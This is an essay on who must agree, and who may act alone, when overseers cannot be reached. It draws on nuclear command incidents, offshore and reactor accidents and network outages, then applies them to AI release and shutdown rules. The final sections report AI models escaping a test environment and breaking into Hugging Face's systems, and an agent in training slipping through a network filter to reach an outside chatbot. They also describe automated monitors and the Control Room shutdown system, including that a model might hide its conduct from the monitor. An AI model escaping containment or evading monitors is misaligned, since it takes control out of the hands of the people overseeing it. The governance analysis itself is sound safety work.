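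Weinberger thought the gunman had probably acted alone but didn't want to depend on that. He ordered the bomber crews already on alert to move from their quarters to their aircraft, which would save about four minutes. He also knew that a Soviet submarine was about two minutes closer than usual. Haig told the press that no alert measures were necessary or contemplated, and then learned that Weinberger had increased the crews' readiness.

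This resembles split-brain, although Haig and Weinberger had been sitting at the same table and no line between them had failed. Each acted on authority he believed was his. After only a few minutes in separate rooms, Haig made a public statement that contradicted an order Weinberger had already given. A foreign government that heard Haig and then detected the crews moving might have suspected deception.

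The tapes make this episode unusually well documented and can be used to correct people's memories. For example, Haig's memoir describes a conversation in which Allen agreed that they had to get to the press room and reassure the public, but Allen found no such exchange on the recordings. However, one participant chose the extracts, and the government has removed some details about the submarine.

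### Three briefcases in August 1991

In August 1991, officials who opposed Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev held him prisoner at his holiday residence in Foros, Crimea, and cut its communications. This time the loss of contact was deliberate, and it removed one of the three people who normally controlled the Soviet nuclear forces. Gorbachev, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each had a briefcase terminal for authorising the use of nuclear weapons. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates what the officers responsible for Gorbachev's terminal later told prosecutors.

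At 4:32 p.m. on 18 August, nearly all the equipment in their guesthouse at the residence went dead. A radio telephone still reached a nearby exchange, but staff there couldn't connect them to Moscow and said only that there was "a breakdown". Soon afterwards General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, told the officer in charge that the outage was deliberate, that it would last 24 hours, and that Gorbachev knew about it. The officer kept trying to restore contact. He checked the direct line to Gorbachev, who was about a hundred metres away, but it was dead too.

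In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who headed the division that connected the president to the nuclear forces, heard that evening that the link had failed for unknown reasons. The next morning, 15 hours after the cut, a duty officer told him that a rockslide had damaged the cable. Boldyrev had just heard on the radio that an emergency committee had replaced Gorbachev, and he realized that the link had been cut deliberately.

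The General Staff then ordered the terminal back to Moscow. Its crew left the residence on the afternoon of 19 August and flew out that evening, after erasing the terminal's memory.

The other two briefcase holders, Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov and General Mikhail Moiseev, supported the coup. The plotters therefore had a quorum if any two of the three holders could authorise a launch, as Wellerstein understands the present Russian system, but not if the president had to be one of them. Boldyrev told prosecutors that the command system could not function without the president's terminal, which supports the view that the president was required.

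Podvig's account is less definite. Before anyone could send a launch order, the leadership had to issue a preliminary command that made the system physically able to transmit it. Podvig believes that the holders of the three briefcases had to agree to this command on a conference call, but notes that there is no reliable information about exactly who had to take part. Yuri Maslyukov, who supervised the Soviet arms industry, said that the General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without the president. Boldyrev and Maslyukov may have been describing different procedures, but if Boldyrev was right about every procedure, the coup had also left the country unable to respond to an attack.

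Individual officers seem to have added their own safeguards. Tsypkin reports that operators in Moscow deactivated Yazov's and Moiseev's terminals after Gorbachev's terminal disappeared. The commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force reportedly agreed to block nuclear orders from the plotters. The evidence for these actions is weaker than the testimony from Foros, because it comes from memoirs, later books and unnamed sources. There is no evidence that Vice President Gennady Yanaev, whom the plotters put in Gorbachev's place, received a briefcase, although Soviet rules provided for giving him one if the president died or left office.

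Tsypkin concludes that the weakness was political rather than technical. The KGB, the Soviet security service, controlled the president's phones and guards, and the General Staff did not resist when the KGB cut him off. Russian President Boris Yeltsin later divided these functions among separate agencies. The five-person company would have a similar weakness if the executive whose AI service Ana and her colleagues oversee also controlled their phones and access badges.

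### Fifty missiles without normal contact

On 23 October 2010, the five launch centres of a Minuteman squadron at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal contact with their 50 missiles for about 45 minutes. *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) gives the Air Force's explanation that one centre had transmitted in the wrong time slot. Air & Space Forces Magazine compares the result to 50 people trying to talk at once on one walkie-talkie channel. Voice of America's *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* (2010) reports that investigators suspected a faulty circuit board and that the same type of part had failed at other missile sites.

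The five centres gave little protection because they all used the communications that one of them had disrupted. Similarly, in Cloudflare's outage, one badly connected machine kept interrupting a healthy majority. The Air Force told the Associated Press (2010) that it had never lost the ability to launch, and Cronk's sources pointed to an airborne control centre that could take over. For those 45 minutes, then, the Air Force relied on a launch capability outside the squadron's usual system, in which five crews vote.

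The crews treated the silence as a fault and isolated it. The Air Force also considered whether there had been tampering, and sent security teams with cameras to all 50 sites, which took several hours. This was sensible because the failure may have weakened the crews' ability to detect intruders or inhibit an unauthorised launch.

*Out of Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) summarises early news stories that attributed the loss of contact to a power failure. The Air Force denied this. The public record consists mostly of statements from the first few days, when the investigation was still under way. These statements give consistent accounts of how long the loss of contact lasted but are weak evidence about its cause.

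### Rules, individuals and missing cases

| Incident | Contact lost for | What people suspected | Main source of restraint | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 warning lines | 4 minutes | An attack or a fault | Rules and a commander's judgement | A newspaper report using Pentagon sources |
| 1962, B-59 | About 2 days | War | Individuals, with some luck | Recollections from decades later |
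| 1981 shooting | About 4 hours | A lone gunman, perhaps a plot | Not tested | Tape recordings |
| 1991 coup | About 3 days | A fault, then a coup | Probably rules, and officers who disabled terminals | Testimony to prosecutors |
| 2010 missile outage | 45 minutes | A fault, perhaps tampering | Not tested | Air Force statements |

B-59 seems to be the only case in which the outcome depended mainly on individuals. In 1961 the rules still required a further order before an attack, and Power was careful not to use all the authority he had. In 1991 the command system probably blocked the plotters, but some officers apparently didn't trust it to do so and disabled the other terminals. Nobody in 1981 or 2010 wanted to launch anything, so those cases can show how confusion or a technical fault spreads, but not what would have restrained someone determined to act.

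Popular accounts tend to give one person all the credit, as Podvig points out in the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. The alarm had probably gone up the chain of command automatically, and there is no evidence that the General Staff was preparing to act on it. Podvig argues that the leadership would at most have issued the preliminary command, which was not a launch order.

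Podvig also describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that sent about 30 Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. All but one recognised the error and ignored the order. Their scepticism prevented a mistaken alert, but in a real attack it could have stopped them from acting.

None of the five incidents led to a launch, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each incident had a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all five would be about 95%. If each had a 20% chance, it would still be about 33%. Five peaceful endings are therefore only about three times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one.

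Even that comparison assumes that historians could have recorded a different ending. If a war would have destroyed the archives and killed the people who might have studied them, anyone able to examine the cases would find five peaceful endings whether the risk was 1% or 20%, so the endings would provide no evidence about which figure was right. A single nuclear torpedo might not have led to destruction on that scale, so the endings probably provide some evidence, though less than if historians had been certain to survive.

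Another bias makes lost contact look more dangerous than it usually is. Journalists and historians rarely write about a line that fails on a quiet night and works again after ten minutes. The well-known cases involve a crisis, a shooting or a coup, so they can't show what proportion of communication failures bring anyone close to a launch.

The five cases also provide little evidence about failure to act. No enemy was attacking in any of them, so the country could not have lost its chance to respond by waiting. A commander who always assumed that silence meant a fault would have avoided a mistaken launch all five times, but would make a disastrous error in the first real attack.

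Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are now known, although almost no official documents about them are available. But the commanders involved in the B-59 incident kept it from the public for more than 30 years, and members of other crews may have died without revealing similar incidents.

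## Industrial accidents and network outages

Unlike the nuclear incidents, accidents on oil platforms and at a nuclear power station did damage while people waited, as did outages of two large communication networks. Few of these cases involved a formal vote. More often, one person had the authority to act but doubted having it, or wanted the agreement of someone hard to reach.

### Claymore keeps pumping

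On the evening of 6 July 1988, gas leaked from a pump on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and exploded. The disaster killed 165 of the 226 people on board and two rescuers. Piper shared its main oil pipeline to shore with two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan. While they kept pumping, their oil could feed the fire through Piper's broken pipes.

Occidental operated both Claymore and Piper. Claymore's installation manager had authority to stop production without asking anyone. British law had required a registered manager to be in charge of each offshore installation since 1971, after an inquiry into an earlier rig collapse called for one person with unquestioned authority on board.

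SINTEF's *Rammebetingelser som bakenforliggende faktorer for ulykker*, a Norwegian research institute's study of the conditions behind accidents, uses the findings of Lord Cullen's public inquiry to reconstruct the manager's evening:

| Time | What he learned or tried | What he decided |
|---|---|---|
| About 22:00 | A distress call reported fire and an explosion on Piper. He telephoned Piper but couldn't get through. | Keep producing, because he thought Piper could control the fire |
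| About 22:15 | A firefighting vessel near Piper described the fire. His operations superintendent wanted to shut the oil line. | Keep producing, because the pipeline pressure was steady |
| 22:20 | The telephone system failed as he called Occidental's emergency centre. The superintendent raised a shutdown again. | Keep producing |
| 22:30 | The vessel reported that the fire was spreading and people were in the water. The superintendent raised a shutdown a third time. | Keep producing, because he thought Piper's fire pumps would cope |
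| 22:38–22:55 | He reached his superiors onshore by satellite. The superintendent shouted that another explosion had engulfed Piper. | Stop |
| About 23:00–23:10 | Claymore shut down gradually. | – |

Witnesses disagreed about the satellite call. The manager testified that he had deliberately consulted no one, because the decision was his, and that he decided to stop when he heard the superintendent shout. The superintendent thought the manager was asking for instructions, and Occidental's production and pipeline manager testified that he had told him to stop. Cullen concluded that the manager had not wanted to take responsibility for a shutdown and began one only when ordered to.

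Claymore's manager didn't need permission to stop pumping, although a popular version of the story, which appears in The Maritime Executive's *July 6 1988 The Piper Alpha Disaster*, says he kept pumping because he didn't have it. If Cullen was right, the manager treated a decision he could make alone as one that required a second person's agreement (a 2-of-2 rule), and he couldn't reach that person because the telephone line was dead.

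The manager also had poor information. He couldn't see Piper at first, the radio channel was crowded and confusing, and the system that should have sent him readings from other platforms had failed. His staff had to note pipeline pressures by hand. He was counting on Piper's fire pumps, and nobody on Piper could tell him they weren't running. The crew had switched the diesel pumps to manual control because divers were working in the water, and two men who went to start them never returned.

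The effect of the delay is less clear. At about 22:20 the fire burst the gas pipeline from Tartan and became far worse. Cullen thought the pipeline would probably have burst later if the other platforms had already stopped producing oil, but he was less sure that stopping after 22:20 would have made much difference. The superintendent first proposed a shutdown only five minutes before the burst. Claymore's gradual shutdown, which protected its compressors, took about ten minutes, so it would have finished too late even if the manager had agreed at once. Only an emergency shutdown, which works immediately, could have stopped the oil in time. Lloyd's Market Association (2025) reports that Claymore's oil flow ended 55 minutes after the first explosion, while SINTEF's times imply 60 to 70 minutes. By either estimate, most of the delay came after the pipeline burst, when stopping the oil was less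 likely to help.

Tartan, run by a different company, also kept producing at first while its manager waited for orders from shore. It shut its gas pipeline to Piper at about 22:30, roughly ten minutes after the pipeline burst.

On Piper itself, the explosion destroyed the control room, and many of the crew gathered in the living quarters to wait for orders. Piper's manager never ordered an evacuation. In Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, a minister reports Cullen's view that instructions might have significantly reduced deaths in the living quarters. All the survivors jumped into the sea or climbed down ropes.

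A weakened two-person check had also contributed to the original leak. Piper's rules required the person in charge of a maintenance job to take the work permit in person to whoever approved it. SINTEF reports that people often skipped this meeting. On 6 July the day shift removed a safety valve from a pump, and the night shift restarted the pump without knowing the valve was missing.

### Two commanders on Deepwater Horizon

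Deepwater Horizon was a floating drilling rig that used its own engines to stay in position over a well. According to the National Academies, a licensed ship's master commanded the rig when it was travelling, and an offshore installation manager was in charge while it was attached to a well. In an emergency, the manager was supposed to hand command to the master. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) found that the rig had this divided command only because of a clerical error in the Marshall Islands, where it was registered.

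On 20 April 2010 the rig was in the Gulf of Mexico, attached to BP's Macondo well. The most important emergency control was a disconnect system that would close the well and release the rig, cutting off the fuel for any fire. The Coast Guard's account gives this sequence:

1. During the evening, the drilling crew noticed abnormal pressures and began to close the well. The master and a senior member of the drilling crew were showing visiting executives round the rig.
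2. At about 21:50 the well blew out and gas alarms went off on the bridge. The bridge crew could have shut down the engines, which might have ignited the gas, but nobody had trained them to decide when to do so.
3. Two explosions followed, and the rig lost all its main electrical power. The emergency should have put the master in charge, but there was no immediate handover.
4. The subsea supervisor, who was on the bridge, tried to activate the disconnect system. The panel seemed to respond normally, but he concluded that the signal had never left it.
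5. The master asked the installation manager for permission to disconnect and received it. By then the supervisor had already tried.
6. With the rig still attached and no power for the fire pumps, the master gave the order to abandon ship.

Eleven people died. The master did not act alone to disconnect the rig because he was unaware that he had the authority. Claymore's manager also could have acted alone and didn't, but he said he knew the decision was his.

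The Coast Guard says only that the confusion over command may have affected the decision to disconnect. The supervisor tried to disconnect without waiting for the two commanders, but the attempt failed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016) found that the explosion had probably also triggered an automatic system designed to cut the drill pipe and seal the well, but that system failed too. An earlier order would therefore have helped only if it had come while the disconnect system still worked, perhaps before the explosions. No emergency had been declared at that stage, so the installation manager was still in charge.

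There was also a gap in command after the evacuation. Eleven vessels sprayed water on the burning rig, but nobody took charge of them for more than 24 hours. The Coast Guard was concentrating on the search for survivors, and the rig's owner, Transocean, had not named anyone to direct the vessels. Some of the water probably collected in the hull, but the spraying also cooled the structure, so the investigators couldn't tell whether it made the rig sink sooner.

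### Fukushima's three centres of decision

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and cut off nearly all power to four of its six reactors. Masao Yoshida, the plant manager, had a video link to the Tokyo headquarters of TEPCO, the plant's owner. Prime Minister Naoto Kan's office was not on that link and depended mainly on telephone calls and a few TEPCO representatives in the building. A local emergency centre meant to bring the parties together had lost power and most of its communications.

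Pressure was building inside the Unit 1 reactor, and the operators needed to release steam before the containment broke. This venting would also release radioactive material. Shortly after midnight Yoshida told his staff to prepare for it. The government approved venting at about 1:30 a.m., but hours later the operators still had not vented the reactor. Kan and his advisers suspected that TEPCO was hesitating. At 6:50 a.m. the industry minister issued a legal order to vent, and Kan flew to the plant to press Yoshida in person.

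Japan's official inquiries found mostly practical reasons for the delay. Without power, workers couldn't open the valves from the control room. They had to plan a route through a dark building with dangerous radiation, and they waited for confirmation that nearby residents had left. The first team set out just after 9 a.m. and partly opened one valve, but radiation forced the next team back. The pressure finally fell at about 2:30 p.m., after workers had connected a portable air compressor. The delay lasted more than 14 hours, and approval took only about an hour and a half of that. People with a poor link to the plant had guessed at motives when the cause was physical, much as the student teams had taken their partners' silence for unwillingness.

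An hour later, a hydrogen explosion wrecked the Unit 1 building. The plant had run short of fresh water for cooling, and at 7:04 p.m. workers began pumping seawater into the reactor. Officials in Kan's office didn't know this and were still discussing whether seawater might restart a nuclear chain reaction. About 20 minutes after the pumping began, a senior TEPCO representative at the office telephoned Yoshida and told him to stop because the prime minister had not yet approved it. TEPCO's headquarters agreed that he should stop.

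Yoshida thought stopping would be dangerous, so he quietly told the man in charge of the pumping to carry on whatever he heard next. He then loudly ordered him to stop, so that those watching on the video link would hear. The pumping never stopped, but when Kan's approval came within the hour, TEPCO recorded it as having restarted. The company disclosed the truth more than two months later.

The people who passed down the order to stop didn't know the state of the reactor, and Yoshida was better placed to judge. But his deception meant that for about an hour everyone above him was planning around a false report. The deception may also have made less difference to the reactor than it seems, because Unit 1's fuel had already melted, and TEPCO later found that some of the water from its fire engines had probably flowed into other pipes instead of the reactor. If headquarters had no way to stop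 the pumps from Tokyo, open refusal would have protected the cooling equally well, though Yoshida might have lost time arguing or been removed from command.

### Outages that disabled the repair crews

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable for about six hours. According to Facebook, an engineer ran a command during routine maintenance to check the capacity of the network that joins the company's data centres. The command disconnected all the data centres. An automatic checking tool should have blocked the command but failed because of a bug.

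The company's address servers made the problem worse. Each was programmed to treat a loss of contact with the data centres as a fault in its own connection, and to signal the rest of the internet to stop sending it traffic. This is a good default when one server loses contact, because the others can take over. But all of them lost contact and withdrew at the same time, so other computers could no longer find Facebook.

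Facebook's engineers couldn't connect to the equipment remotely because both the normal network and the separate emergency network were down. Many of the internal tools they used to diagnose faults had also stopped working. The company sent people to the data centres, where strict security slowed them down, and employees elsewhere told reporters that their badges no longer opened office doors. Facebook had also designed the routers to be hard to alter by hand, even for people who got inside.

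Facebook defended this trade-off, arguing that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. Its drills, in which it takes a data centre or a whole region offline, helped engineers restore services without overloading them. It had never practised losing the entire network between data centres, and promised afterwards to look for ways to simulate this.

On 8 July 2022, the Canadian telecommunications company Rogers had an outage that lasted about 26 hours and affected more than 12 million customers. During an upgrade, staff removed a filter from some routers, which then sent the core of the network more information than it could handle. An independent review for Canada's telecommunications regulator reported that Rogers had originally rated the upgrade as high-risk but lowered the rating for this stage after earlier stages went well.

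Rogers ran its mobile and wired services over one core network, which its engineers also used to manage the equipment. Many employees also relied on Rogers for their own phones and home internet. When the core failed, the people who had to agree on a repair couldn't easily call one another or see the error records, and they took about 14 hours to identify the cause. Some staff had SIM cards from rival companies for such an emergency. Customers' emergency calls failed because many phones stayed connected to Rogers' radio masts, which were still working, instead of switching to another company's network.

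Afterwards, Rogers decided to separate its mobile and wired cores and to build a management network that didn't depend on either. It also gave more of its essential staff backup connections from other companies. At the government's request, Canada's large telecommunications companies agreed to carry one another's emergency calls and help one another during major outages.

### Letting the person on the spot stop

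One remedy is to let whoever is closest to the danger stop the process alone, but that person must know they have this authority and be willing to use it without reassurance. Claymore's manager and Deepwater Horizon's master both had such authority, which shows that putting it in writing isn't enough.

A manager's willingness to stop operations without approval depends partly on how the company treats mistakes. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs £1 million, and failing to stop in a real emergency costs £100 million. A manager should then stop whenever the chance of a real emergency is above 1%. When the chance is close to 1%, about 99 out of 100 stops will turn out to be unnecessary. If the company punishes managers for those stops, they will learn to wait for a superior's approval.

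Frequent false stops also lead people to disable the equipment. On Deepwater Horizon, standard practice was to set some gas detectors to report to a panel without sounding an alarm, because false alarms woke sleeping crew members. The crew had also bypassed a system that would automatically cut off electrical power if ventilation safeguards failed. The chief electrician had heard that it had been bypassed for five years and that the whole fleet did the same.

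Larken (1995), in *Practical Emergency Management*, quotes Cullen's remark that an installation manager needs command ability which is "not a feature of normal management posts". Larken, a former submarine officer who trained such managers, points out that they may face a major emergency only once or twice in a career, or never. Under stress, some denied the problem, occupied themselves with trivia or accepted the first answer they were offered. Others became so absorbed in the details of fighting a fire that they neglected the wider plan. Larken ran a company that sold this training, and his evidence is professional experience rather than a comparison of trained and untrained managers.

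*Selecting Managers for a Hazardous Environment* (Slaven and Flin, 1994) found that oil companies chose managers for hazardous sites mainly on past performance, appraisals and recommendations. Past performance in a quiet year shows little about how someone will act in a fire, so companies had begun to use simulated emergencies for training and assessment.

A company can also reduce the need for courage by making the decision in advance. If Claymore had been required to shut down whenever a connected platform sent a distress call and then didn't answer for ten minutes, its manager would have had to start shutting down at about 22:10. A gradual shutdown would have finished at about the time Tartan's pipe burst, and an emergency shutdown well before it. The rule would also cause unnecessary shutdowns when a distress call turned out to be minor and the radio channel was merely busy.

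### Separate channels, deputies and drills

A second channel helps only if it survives whatever destroys the first. Claymore's satellite link kept working, though the manager still needed several minutes to get through, while Facebook's emergency network failed along with its main one. Rogers employees who had a SIM card from a rival company could still communicate. Such a card is cheap, but somebody has to keep it active and know their colleagues' backup numbers. A separate management network costs much more and gives attackers another way in, so it needs the same strict protection that can slow a repair.

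Deputies allow a group to continue when its leader is missing. *Industry Guidelines for the Management of Competence and Training in Emergency Response* (2010), from the British offshore industry's trade body, OGUK, treats the installation manager's emergency deputy as a separate role and covers regular practice under its own heading. Deputies need the same training as the manager, and someone has to cover their ordinary work while they practise. If a deputy takes over from a leader who is merely late, the group may end up with two commanders, as Deepwater Horizon did.

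A clear trigger reduces that danger. In the five-person company, Dara could take charge if Ana hasn't joined the emergency call within five minutes, and stay in charge until she says aloud that she is handing it back. But if Ana is working on the emergency elsewhere and can't join the call, both may still give orders. Like the night operator, the deputy could be allowed only to pause the AI service, which would reduce the damage.

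Drills test whether people know these rules and whether the channels work. Deepwater Horizon's crew held fire drills at the same time on the same day every week, and excused the drilling staff. They never practised for a blowout that would force them to abandon the rig. The Coast Guard thought the weekly routine might have made the crew complacent, and recommended that international rules cover how random drills should be and how often they happen. On Piper Alpha there had been no full-scale shutdown drill for three years.

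Realistic drills are disruptive and risky. An unannounced shutdown loses production and may cause an accident, and disconnecting a live network may cause the outage that the company is trying to prevent. A safer exercise is to bar a team from using its normal phones and chat system for an hour and see whether it can still assemble a quorum. This would have revealed much of Rogers' problem.

### Two approvals and an emergency route

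Computer engineers also use quorum rules for changes to important systems. Under Google's version, called multi-party authorization, the system carries out an engineer's request for a sensitive action only after another authorised person approves it. Like the Air Force's two-person rule, this guards against mistakes and malice.

The second approval causes delay, and its value depends on whether the approver understands the request. An engineer who receives 50 requests a day may approve them without reading them, and a junior employee may not want to refuse a manager. Google's engineers advise giving approvers enough information to judge a request and a way to refer suspicious ones to the security team.

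During an outage, the approver may be unreachable or the approval system may have failed. Google therefore provides break-glass access, an emergency route around normal approval, which it logs and later reviews. It restricts this route to the small teams that keep a service running, and in some cases to rooms with extra physical security. The teams test the route regularly, because one that nobody has tried for two years may not work.

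Break-glass access weakens the rule requiring a second approval. An insider can claim an emergency to avoid that approval, and honest staff may use the route simply because it is faster. If it is used 200 times a year and only four of those are real emergencies, reviewers could easily miss one malicious use among the other 196. The company can keep non-emergency use low by making ordinary approval quick and asking for a written explanation each time someone uses break-glass access.

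Reviewing an action afterward may deter an employee from copying a secret AI model, but it can't undo the copying. Break-glass access is therefore safer for actions the company can reverse, such as pausing a service or restoring yesterday's settings.

An emergency route that has to work when everything else has failed can't depend on the central system that checks identities and keeps logs. An attacker who can bring down that system might then gain access to a less closely watched route. One solution is to keep a physical key in a sealed container on site and have the local machine store its own record, but the company is then relying again on locks and guards, which delayed Facebook's engineers.

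### The accidents that inquiries don't see

Like histories of nuclear incidents, inquiries rarely examine cases where waiting was the right decision. Larken wrote that offshore companies were reporting around 100 gas releases a year, about ten of them as large as the leak that started the Piper Alpha disaster. Evidently, such releases didn't usually destroy a platform. If managers on neighbouring platforms kept pumping during some of them, their decision saved money and did no harm, and they never had to explain it to an inquiry.

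This makes it hard to say how often Claymore's manager would have been right to wait. Preventing one disaster may justify many unnecessary stops, but the inquiry's evidence alone can't show how many there would be. GitHub's long outage, which began when software moved control of its databases after contact was lost for less than a minute, is one of the few well-documented cases of acting too soon.

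Inquiries can also miss serious errors that happened to do no damage. Larken mentions a gas release in which a control room operator accidentally overrode the emergency shutdown system and isolated the fire pumps. Gas entered the turbine intakes but didn't explode. If a spark had ignited it, the accident might have become as well known as Piper Alpha.

Investigators know the outcome, so the warning signs look clearer to them than they were at the time. At 22:15 Claymore's manager had a steady pressure reading and believed Piper's pumps were working. Readers of the inquiry know that the pumps were off and that a gas pipe would burst five minutes later. Hindsight also makes Yoshida's disobedience look better. If seawater had made the reactor more dangerous, people might now cite his case as a reason to obey headquarters.

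The evidence is often incomplete. Many of the people who could have explained the first minutes on Piper Alpha died, and most of the equipment sank. The surviving witnesses to Claymore's satellite call had reasons to defend their own conduct, and their accounts conflict on the central question of who made the decision. Facebook conducted the investigation into its own outage.

A company that already records each overseer's absence and its cause could fill some of these gaps by also recording how long the silence lasted, what people thought at the time, and whether they waited or acted. After a few hundred entries, it could estimate how often silence on its own lines means trouble and use that estimate to set the time limits in its fallback rules.

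## AI release and shutdown: who must agree, and what if they cannot be reached

Claymore's manager could have stopped the oil alone but seems to have waited for someone else to agree. Staff at an AI company could make the same mistake, and the risk depends partly on the company's written rules. They can specify whose agreement a decision needs, who may act alone and what happens if nobody answers, and they can require people to practise. Most of the rules in force or under discussion in late 2026 name a decision-maker, but far fewer cover what happens if nobody answers or require practice.

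### Advice and consent inside companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could contribute to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the evidence on these models and recommends whether to release them. The chief executive or their designee makes the final decision and may do so without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".

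The oversight quorum for a release is one person, the leader, because the group only advises. The group's chair, not a majority of its members, makes any final decision the group needs. OpenAI's leadership appoints the chair and members for one year at a time.

This arrangement can't deadlock when advisers are on aircraft or asleep, but it gives up much of the protection of requiring a second consent. Suppose the leader and the group would each, independently, mistakenly approve a dangerous release 5% of the time. If both had to consent, the chance of a wrongful release would be 0.25%. If the group only advised and the leader accepted half of its objections, the chance would be about 2.6%. If the leader decided without hearing from the group, it would be 5%.

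Requiring both consents would also make a quorum harder to assemble. But a release can usually wait a day for an answer, so this difficulty is a better reason to let one person stop a model than release one.

OpenAI's board can later reverse the leader's decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports. Reversing a release takes the model away from users but can't undo what they have already done with it.

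If a severe risk develops quickly, the framework lets staff ask the advisory group to process a report urgently, and the group's chair should coordinate an immediate response with the leadership. The framework sets no deadline for this process and no order of succession if neither the chief executive nor a designated person can be reached. The chief executive could solve the succession problem by naming a stand-in beforehand and telling everyone when the stand-in's authority begins. Otherwise two executives could each believe they were in charge, as Haig and Weinberger did after President Reagan was shot.

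The 2025 version also gave lower priority to safety drills. OpenAI said it was moving to continuous red-teaming, in which people attack a system's safeguards to find weaknesses. Red-teaming can show whether a model still refuses a dangerous request, but it doesn't test whether the chair can be reached by phone at night.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have given more weight to consent. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since replaced, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, which, read literally, was a 2-of-2 rule. Anthropic also promised to run exercises for emergencies such as a pause in training or the theft of a model. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required a governance body to approve the safety case before general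 release of a model with certain dangerous capabilities. The framework listed several possible bodies but did not specify how many members had to agree.

OpenAI may soon change its rules. In August 2026 it announced that it would develop the framework further, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* described this as a rewrite of a document that largely dated from 2023. But none of the nine posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page between 7 October and 9 November was a new version of the framework. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, refers readers to the 2025 rules for decisions about release.

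One rule in that second framework requires several people to approve access to an unreleased model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Incidents follow a different procedure, in which staff assess the severity, notify the appropriate teams and, if necessary, contain the incident. The framework doesn't name anyone who may order a model to be stopped. A more detailed internal plan may do so, and it would need to, because an engineer who sees a problem at night has to know whose permission they don't need before acting.

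### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

OpenAI wrote a clearer rule for its research after two events in summer 2026. In July, several of its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that an unreleased model called Astra might be capable of the most serious kind of cyberattack the framework covers.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new procedure in which automated monitors watch research models for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. The teams then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

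Under this default, doubt is a reason to stop, so an engineer doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous, as the superintendent on Claymore in effect had to do while the fire spread. But the rule relies on the same people both to investigate and to pause. If nobody answers the page, the run won't be paused unless a machine does it. The published rule also leaves open whether the security team may pause a run while the research team insists the alarm is false.

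An incident on 20 September tested part of this arrangement. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an agent in training found a gap in the network filter around its test environment and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert came about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

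If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the pause came about two hours late. The people could be reached and no vote delayed them, so changing the size of the quorum would probably not have helped. The company had relied on an automatic stop, which failed. OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models and decided not to resume training this one.

### A switch that stops everything when it breaks

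Before this incident, OpenAI had told members of Congress that it was building an automated shutdown (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). In November it introduced Control Room, a central system that tracks the jobs in which research models produce output. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the longest delay between a decision to intervene and the end of a model's output is 35 seconds.

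凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, explains the steps:

1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of a model in training. Depending on the risk, it raises an alarm or pauses the job itself.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks to run the model, the machine that runs it checks whether the job still has permission.
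4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the machine refuses.

The machines keep a temporary record of permissions, which causes the delay of up to 35 seconds. A job can continue on an old permission until that record is refreshed, much as a site with a lease can keep running a service until the lease ends. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay.

The monitor can pause a job without any human agreeing or even being awake. Control Room's rule for stopping is therefore close to a 1-of-n rule, in which any one of n parties can stop a job, and one of those parties is a computer program. This protects against absent staff but not against a model that hides its conduct from the monitor.

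A faster switch also has limited value if people decide slowly. In the September incident, the first alert took 12 minutes. If staff had then used their full half hour and the switch had taken 35 seconds, the agent would have been online for nearly 43 minutes. An instant switch would have cut that time by little more than 1%. The company would gain much more by letting the monitor pause a job at once and having staff investigate while it is stopped.

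If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the machines are set to refuse all requests from the jobs it covers until it works again. This prevents an intruder from keeping a dangerous job running by disabling Control Room. But an intruder or an ordinary software fault could also halt a great deal of research at once. Facebook's address servers had a similar default, and a single mistaken command took all of them out of service.

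This is probably a good trade-off for research, since an experiment can resume the next morning. By November the default covered all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company was extending it to others. Its public services run on a more centralised system with its own arrangements for withdrawing a model. Refusing every request there could cut off a hospital or a power company because of a fault unrelated to the model's behaviour.

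### One secretary and two consultations

A company may not want to stop a profitable model, or may not believe it is dangerous. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran responded to the Hugging Face breach with the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. In the 13 July draft, the Secretary acts through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency and "in consultation with" the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

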